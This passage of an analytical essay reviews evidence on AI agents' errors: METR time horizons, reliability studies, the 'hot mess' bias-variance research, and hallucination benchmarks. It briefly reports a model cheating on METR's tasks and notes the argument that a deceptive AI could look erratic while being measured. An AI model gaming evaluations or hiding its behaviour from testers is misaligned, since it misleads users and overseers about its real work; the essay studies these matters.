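The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval on the 50% horizon ran from about 5 hours to about 60. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. One possible bias, still untested, could distort the trend too. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the easier ones.

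The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early growth in the time horizon may have exaggerated gains in ability, but recent growth is harder to dismiss for this reason.

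OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. A user who asked for working software would not have received it from a model that cheated. But cheating is hard to classify as a modelling error, because the model may understand its situation very well, including how the test is scored.

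### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task (measured in human time), however long it has already worked. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance. If the half-life is H, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

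2^(−t/H)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. By the same formula, it reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

Under Ord's formula, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. In METR's figures, it is 4.3 to 10.3 times as long. These estimates are rough and all depend on the same set of tasks, but all six ratios are above 3.1. Recent agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than the formula predicts.

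A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how likely an agent is to fail at them. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half a half-life of 4 hours. The agent's 50% horizon is then about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon about 10 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. It completes 25% of four-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the group with the longer half-life. A single half-life of 45 minutes would predict less than 3%.

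METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a separate coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six on only one task in 64. Ord's formula therefore describes individual tasks poorly, but it is still a useful first approximation. It correctly implies that a system which succeeds half the time on long tasks may be unreliable on much shorter ones.

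### Whether reliability catches up

Arvind Narayanan uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what agents can do and what they do dependably. In the conversation with Cotra, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would close it. Cotra suspected that the gap came from agents lacking one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own errors. If so, reliability might improve quickly once agents acquired those abilities, without years of practice on each kind of task.

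Stephan Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from capability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They asked, for example, whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task and whether it copes with small changes in the instructions. Across 14 models, recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

METR's data is more encouraging, at least for its own tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. If the 50% horizon is six times the 80% horizon and both double every 129 days, as Metavert reports, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about 11 months. Agents would then fail a fifth of the time on tasks of a length at which they now fail half the time. Users who lengthened their tasks at the same pace would again notice no gain.

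How much reliability people need depends on how much harm a mistake does. Narayanan gives the example of an AI tool that writes research reports, which was more useful than one that shops online because a reader can discard a bad report but a bad purchase costs money. Nobody knows how close agents are to very high reliability, even on METR's tasks. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that it succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute, while Ord's formula gives more than four minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

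*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists predictions shared by people who expect very rapid AI progress and people who do not. Both groups expect existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028. They also expect AI systems to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, because of errors in rare cases.

### Hard problems with checkable answers

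In 2026 AI produced some of its most impressive results in research mathematics, where success would be unlikely if difficulty alone caused errors. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). AI also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and in November mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

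Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a correct answer can be easy to recognise even when it is very hard to find. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. When OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, the result came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line.

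A system can make many mistakes and still succeed if its answers are reliably checked. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being right, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a perfect checker will find. Without a checker, someone picking one of the 300 at random has only a 1% chance of picking a correct proof. The published result looks the same whether the system was right on the first attempt or the 300th, so we cannot infer from these achievements how often AI makes mistakes while working on a problem.

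Checkable answers also make reinforcement learning easier, because a program can grade each attempt. It is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

On one view, capable agents err because they move into domains that are both harder and messier. Mathematics can be hard without being messy. A famous open problem is about as hard as problems get, but its rules are exact and complete, and no unexpected fact about the world can make a valid proof wrong. AI's success on such problems is therefore strong evidence that difficulty alone need not bring errors back. It is much weaker evidence about domains where an agent may misunderstand its situation and get no feedback that reveals the mistake.

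### Work without an answer key

Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as changing circumstances and mistakes that cannot be undone. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, but they improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks. The range of messiness was limited, since no task had more than 8 of the features, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have at least 9.

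METR's November 2026 update extended its tests further into work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

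Another approach is to give an agent one realistic project and watch closely. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with a person stepping in only once, over an avoidable problem. A single success cannot give an error rate, but it shows that an agent can get through a long process involving an outside company's rules. Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate what AI can do by favouring tasks that are easy to specify and mark, and may understate it by limiting the time and money an agent can spend.

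In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The results in mathematics and the failures on METR's and Epoch's judgement tasks fit that description but do not establish that the chasm is growing. That would require repeated measurements of open-ended work on a scale comparable to the one for checkable work, which a series of failures to meet a fixed standard does not provide.

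### Progress that pass marks can hide

The same evidence could also mean that AI has been improving steadily at open-ended work, but people notice only whether the result is good enough to use. If every model's research proposals fall below that standard, users see repeated failure even if each model comes closer.

In a small experiment, twelve models released over several years each made three attempts to reproduce a published AI experiment. In the original, two programs debate which digit an image shows, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They reveal a few pixels at a time to a judge who sees nothing else. The experimenter listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction. When each attempt was judged as a whole, almost all failed until GPT-5, and then most succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, years earlier.

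Simple arithmetic can produce such a jump. Suppose an attempt meets each of 14 requirements independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the individual errors but leaves the overall result almost unchanged. A rise from 90% to 99% turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Systems could therefore be improving rapidly even with no useful test designs in November 2026, and useful ones could appear quite suddenly.

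This reading can be true even if the gap is growing, since AI could be improving at both kinds of work but faster at the kind that can be checked. The experiment is also a favourable case because it used a published paper with a known method, so someone could write down what a correct answer required. Nobody can do that for a research idea whose value will take ten years to judge.

Pass marks can hide failures as well as progress. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people assessed their work as a whole than when an automatic test marked it. In the debate experiment, some later attempts looked right but had a single misplaced sign in the code. The program ran normally, but the error made the debater assigned to argue for the wrong digit help its opponent.

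## Long tasks: whether the remaining errors are systematic or erratic

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. An incoherent agent, or "hot mess", acts in ways that undermine one another and do not consistently pursue a single goal. If this is right, the failures of very capable AI systems will look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of the wrong goal.

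*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes the first evidence, a small survey by Sohl-Dickstein. Four people drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments, with one person covering each category. Five others ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as an attempt to achieve a single fixed goal. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell any of them the hypothesis. In each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

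The survey is weak evidence about errors because it measured the opinions of a few people, and those who ranked coherence often disagreed with one another. They may also have been judging how easy each entity is to understand. An ant's goals are easy to see, but a large company pursues many goals at once, some of which outsiders can't see, so it can seem incoherent to them even if it achieves most of its goals.

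### Splitting a model's errors in two

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They had AI models attempt the same questions at least 30 times each and split the resulting error into bias and variance. In the earlier example of the newcomers' guesses about a drive, variance was the disagreement between separate learners. Here it is the disagreement between repeated attempts by one trained model. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

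error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

At 0, the model makes the same error every time. At 1, its attempts scatter around the right answer, and their average is correct.

A driver who wrongly believes that the fish store closes at seven will arrive too late every time, while one who sometimes forgets the turn will miss the store only on some evenings. Settled false beliefs and wrong goals therefore tend to appear as bias, and slips as variance. Ignorance can also appear as variance, because an agent that has no idea of the answer may guess differently on each attempt. A wrong answer key would also look like bias, and Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys are correct.

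A model can make far fewer errors and still become more incoherent by this measure. Suppose a model writes a program that has to pass one test, and passes with probability p. On the measure Hägele and colleagues use for coding, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Error-incoherence is the share of that total due to variance, which is p, so it rises as the failure rate falls.

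| Chance of passing | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 95% |

Total error falls by a factor of 16 from the first row to the last, while error-incoherence rises from 20% to 95%. If the model in the last row took a second test that it always failed, its error-incoherence over the two tests would drop below 5%, because almost all of its error would be the same failure repeated. A model that has nearly mastered its tasks may therefore have much higher error-incoherence than one that keeps failing a few of them.

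### Longer attempts and more erratic errors

The study covered three leading reasoning models from the summer of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to disconnection. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample.

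Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more erratic on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on coding tasks that took more actions. The table shows that failing more often does not by itself raise error-incoherence, which would fall if a harder test only lowered the model's chance of passing. This counters one reader's view that the finding is trivial because models make more mistakes on complex tasks.

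A better objection is that models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty and length are hard to separate. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were considerably more erratic. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may have nothing to do with the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. The experiment does not rule this out, but users would still see more erratic errors when the reasoning is long, whatever the cause.

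Longer reasoning alone probably does not make errors more erratic. Users can set how much a model reasons before it answers, and a larger allowance improved accuracy and made errors slightly less erratic for every model except Sonnet 4. Errors became much more erratic only when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on that question. One plausible reading is that a model reasons for unusually long because its reasoning has gone wrong.

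Studies of agents support this reading to some extent. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) covers repeated attempts by 11 model families at tasks that require tools. Successful attempts at a task tend to follow a common path of tool use. On tasks that a model sometimes failed, its attempts varied most in how closely they followed this path, and the failures came from gradual drift rather than one early mistake. On tasks that it always failed, it took a wrong path fairly consistently. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) suggests that drift may reinforce itself because "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

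### Larger models

To study size, Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, grouping the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models' errors were less erratic on the easiest questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Two families of models without built-in reasoning showed a similar pattern, except that Llama 3's errors did not become more erratic with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

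Total error matters more than error-incoherence in judging whether capability removes errors, and total error fell as models grew. Performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence could still rise there because bias shrank at a similar rate in every difficulty group, while variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. On hard questions, larger models' average answers therefore improved faster than their consistency, though both improved.

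The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial task. They trained small models, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking many small steps downhill. Each model saw its current position and predicted the next step. It then continued for 2,048 steps using its own predictions, so small errors could accumulate. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

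This variance is different in kind from the variance on the multiple-choice questions. It is variance between runs from 4,096 different starting points. The small models always chose their most likely output, so a second run from the same starting point would have repeated any error exactly.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger models might make more erratic errors because a system with broader capabilities has more possible states and actions, which makes it harder to train the system to pursue one goal consistently. They did not test this explanation.

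### The dispute over the conclusions

In February 2026, RobertM (2026) sharply criticised the study in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objects first that a ratio does not measure the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it would hardly ever be wrong, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Second, he argues that the results for size are mixed, and lean towards errors becoming less erratic, or not changing, as models get larger. Third, he says that experiments on small models cannot support predictions about a superintelligence.

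The first objection is correct, as the table shows, and it applies more to the word "incoherence" than to the measurements. The second is largely right about the language models. On Gemma 3, for instance, error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. Whether the evidence as a whole leans either way depends on how much weight the reader gives the artificial task and the survey.

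One of the researchers replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. He also agreed that some of the writing overstated the results' implications, especially about superintelligence. A later reply from the team defended extrapolation in principle, arguing that trends in the error of small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones, so measured trends may predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments do. This argument is reasonable when trends are smooth, but the trend with size on the hardest questions is not.

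Hägele and colleagues also revised the paper and its accompanying blog post. In the revised post, they call the measure "error incoherence", state that total error falls as models grow, and describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent". They call the effect of long reasoning their most robust finding. They also add the limitation that bias and variance can be measured only where there is a well-defined target, such as a right answer or a set of tests. In the paper, they still conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently.

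Part of the dispute is about goals. David Johnston, who commented on the critique, argued that a highly capable AI with a wrong goal should fail the same way each time, so erratic failures are some evidence against that danger. RobertM answered that a deceptive AI could seem erratic but friendly while people were measuring it. Neither argument bears much on modelling errors, since an AI with entirely good goals can still be consistently wrong about the world.

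### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole analysis on models from late 2026, but *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has data for a rough comparison. Engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to large software projects, along with graders that award partial credit. Seven models attempted each task five times. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of a model's five scores on the same task, averaged across tasks.

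| Model | Average score | Spread, in points | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 13.6 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 7.3 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 16.9 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 11.0 | 9 | 1 |

The gap between the top two scores is small enough to be due to chance, but Opus 5.5 was almost twice as erratic as GPT-6 Astra, so two models can be about equally capable and fail in quite different ways. GPT-6 Astra also took far fewer steps (a median of 33 per attempt, against 160 for Opus 5.5), which fits the finding about length. But Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most steps of any model and was less erratic than Opus 5.5.

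The published averages also put bounds on error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, if each attempt's error is measured as the square of its distance from full credit. That share is between about a tenth and about a third for Opus 5.5, and less than a fifth for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the error of the two strongest models was therefore a shortfall that recurred on every attempt.

This does not refute Hägele and colleagues, because the designers chose these tasks for being hard for current models, which tends to select tasks on which models fail consistently. But it is a good reason not to assume that the newest models' errors on long tasks are mostly erratic. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns that in all such data, attempts launched together may share infrastructure, so one fault can make several fail at once. Comparing attempts from different batches avoids this problem.

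### What repetition can and cannot fix

The distinction matters in practice because repetition can remove erratic errors but not systematic ones. If someone averages E independent attempts, the expected squared error becomes

bias² + variance / E

Suppose two models each have a total error of 0.20. In the first, 0.16 is variance and the rest is bias², so averaging 16 attempts cuts the total to 0.05. In the second, 0.16 is bias² and the rest is variance, so the same averaging cuts the total only to 0.1625. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

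When answers cannot be averaged, one can take a vote. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over three wrong options, the right answer will almost always win a vote among 101 attempts. If its other answers are all the same wrong option, the right answer will win only about 2% of the time, so voting is much less accurate than a single attempt.

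Real models often repeat themselves in this way. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports an experiment where models proposed many plans for a task and the most common plan won. In 24 of the 25 cases where a wrong plan won with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the same plan won again in an independent run. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models stood in for individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and five runs represented the worst-served group no better than one run did.

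Partial repetition also reduces the benefit. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from a mathematics competition for AI, gives the number of independent votes that N attempts are worth as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. An obvious remedy is to tell the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, so that it makes different mistakes, but this did not help in the competition.

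The formula makes voting look slightly worse than it is. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a proof that correlated voters still reach the right answer with enough votes, unless a shared cause, such as a false belief from training, sometimes makes them more likely to be wrong than right. In that case, some error remains however many votes are added.

Averaging over repeated attempts is also impossible for many actions in long tasks, such as deleting a customer's database. An agent can still reconsider a decision several times before it acts, which would catch many erratic errors of judgement. But if the decision rests on a false assumption that a backup exists, the agent will probably reach the same decision each time.

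## Whether capable systems know where their models fail

An agent that doubted whether a backup existed could check before deleting anything. If agents can tell where their models are unreliable, they can close the incompetence gap by declining more often, so harder domains need not lead to more errors.

### Answering only some of the questions

In what statisticians call selective prediction, a system has a rule for when to withhold a prediction. Usually it answers only when its confidence exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions answered. It also reduces the error rate on those answers, but only if the system tends to be more confident when it is right.

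Suppose a system can sort questions into three groups, which it answers correctly 95%, 70% and 20% of the time. An ordinary batch of 100 questions contains 40, 30 and 30 from these groups, while a harder batch of 100 contains 10, 20 and 70.

| Groups answered | Ordinary batch: answers given | Share wrong | Harder batch: answers given | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 | 35% | 100 | 63% |
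| 95% and 70% | 70 | 16% | 30 | 22% |
| 95% only | 40 | 5% | 10 | 5% |

A system that answers everything makes far more errors on the harder batch. A system that answers only the questions in the 95% group keeps its error rate at 5% but answers 10 questions instead of 40.

Answering only the questions in the highest-confidence group works only if the system keeps sorting questions accurately. If it gets just 60% of that group right in an unfamiliar domain, 40% of its answers will be wrong, and users will get no warning from its stated confidence. Declining also has drawbacks outside a quiz. A program that stops halfway through moving money between accounts may do more harm than one that never started.

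### A test that lets models decline

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which a program wrote from authoritative sources. Models may not search the web or use other tools. Under the instructions, they should answer only if they are confident, and declining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. Another AI model grades the replies. For this question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. If a model replies that it would need to check a table, that counts as declining.

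The firm calls wrong answers hallucinations, and computes

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. The two shares differ greatly in the following invented case, where every guess is wrong.

| | Cautious system | Better-informed system |
|---|---|---|
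| Questions it knows | 30% | 55% |
| Share of the rest on which it guesses | 11% | 59% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 20% | 33% |

The better-informed system gives nearly twice as many right answers as the cautious one, and more than three times as many wrong ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, on which the better-informed system leads 28 to 22. The cautious system would be the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one did good.

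In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. The rates below come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and two of its articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" is how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
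| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

The most knowledgeable model on the test, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which means it gets about 12% wrong. This implies a hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that were answered wrongly rather than declined, of roughly 57%. That is about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, yet only about 13% of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gives are wrong. The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9 has a rate of 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the nine, its rate rises to 60%, although it has made no new mistake.

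A low hallucination rate does not require much capability either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, the lowest after the two Gemini models. Suppose a model could answer 60% of questions correctly but declined nine in ten at random. Its hallucination rate would be about 4%, yet 40% of the answers it gave would be wrong. A low rate is good evidence that a model recognises what it doesn't know only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

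When the test began in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues found that general capability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were both 39% accurate, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

### Why models guess

Part of the explanation may be how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. They argue that guessing survives the later stages of training that are meant to remove it because developers optimise their models for such tests.

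A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − L(1 − p)

if it answers. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, with a penalty of 3 when it is more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9 when it is more than 90% sure.

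Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice each, check whether the two answers agreed, and decline to answer if they did not. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this change, but with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28.

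GPT-5 therefore had useful information about which of its answers were doubtful, but did not use it until the researchers added the check. Like voting, the check will probably still miss errors that come from a settled false belief.

Kalai and colleagues also stated the scoring rule in the question. The models declined more often as the penalty for mistakes rose, but they were still badly overconfident. Without the added check, all four scored below zero under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question.

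Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, because a few specialised tests cannot outweigh all the others that reward guessing. At least one prominent ranking has moved in this direction. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's headline index of general capability, and avoiding hallucinations makes up another 5%.

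Even if no intelligence can remove all error, one that recognises the limits of its knowledge need not give false answers when it reaches them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that no model will ever reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

### From fewer refusals to more

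In 2024, progress seemed to be making models less likely to admit ignorance. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on tasks including additions, anagrams, and geography and science questions. The researchers measured difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail, and classified each reply as correct, wrong or avoiding the question.

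Zhou and colleagues found that larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers but avoided far fewer questions. These models gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models would have avoided, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Models generally did not avoid hard questions more than easy ones. The researchers looked for a range of difficulty where errors were improbable because the model either never failed or always declined. They found none, though GPT-4 came close on the easier science questions. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could see were hard.

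Many of the older models' "avoidant" replies were text that did not answer the question, rather than admissions of ignorance, so the fall in avoidance was not purely a loss of caution. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a later addendum, Zhou and colleagues gave dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including the early reasoning model o1-preview, but examples cannot show how common such failures are.

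Since then, some developers have reversed the trend. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower. The Gemini 4 models are at 4% to 11% on the revised questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. A model that only declined more often would probably have given fewer right answers, so the rise in accuracy suggests that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at telling which answers to withhold.

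Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction that September. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, up from 22% for Fable 5, and the net score did not change. Greater knowledge does not automatically make a model more likely to decline to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, and how developers train it probably matters more.

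It is less clear whether users can safely rely on the newest models within some range of difficulty. AA-Omniscience consists of questions that only an expert should be able to answer, so it cannot measure how often models fail at easy tasks. It also includes an instruction to decline when unsure, which users seldom give.

### When the categories are wrong

Each question in these tests has one correct answer, and a model only has to notice when it doesn't know that answer. An agent in a new domain may face the harder problem of describing the situation with the wrong concepts. Recognising this is different from being calibrated on familiar questions.

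An example from Kalai and colleagues shows how an agent can be calibrated and still miss something obvious. An old type of language model predicts each word from only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half of such sentences are about women, the model can give each ending a 50% chance and be perfectly calibrated. Its record would suggest that the ending is random, although anyone who read the whole sentence would know which ending was right. Such misspecification makes an agent less useful but not necessarily dangerous, because an agent that is only 50% sure can decline.

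Misspecification is more dangerous when it leaves the agent confident. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. Language models receive text in chunks that are often several letters long, which makes it hard for them to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

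R1's success is evidence that greater capability can remove a modelling error, even one caused by how a system represents its input. It is weaker evidence that R1 recognised the problem, because it may have used a method that avoids the problem without recognising that the usual chunks were misleading.

A general way to discover that one's categories are wrong, without knowing the right ones, is to compare the best available hypothesis with the results. The agent described earlier considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. If the agent is practically certain of two in three after 10,000 tosses, it should have seen about 6,667 heads, with a standard deviation of 47, but it will have seen about 5,000. This gap immediately reveals the problem, which the agent could not find by comparing the two hypotheses with each other, because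 one of them will always look better. The agent can then stop betting on the coin before it has considered that the coin might be fair.

A capable agent could presumably make such checks more often and more thoroughly than a person. But the checks require enough results to distinguish a wrong model from bad luck. They would protect a heating controller that gets new results every day, but do much less for someone releasing a self-spreading organism.

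Tests of factual recall provide little evidence about whether today's systems make these checks unprompted. The ARC-AGI-3 games are more relevant because players must discover the rules for themselves, but a low score does not show whether a model suspected that its idea of the rules was wrong. The program that predicted models' failures from demand ratings offers a hint, since it became less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks. But a model may have information about its own uncertainty that an outside program lacks.

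## Forecasting world events and life outcomes as a test

Forecasting contests test an agent's model of the world on questions that nobody can answer yet. Typical questions are whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing before the middle of March and how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter. A system cannot have memorised the answers, and its forecasts can later be checked against what happened.

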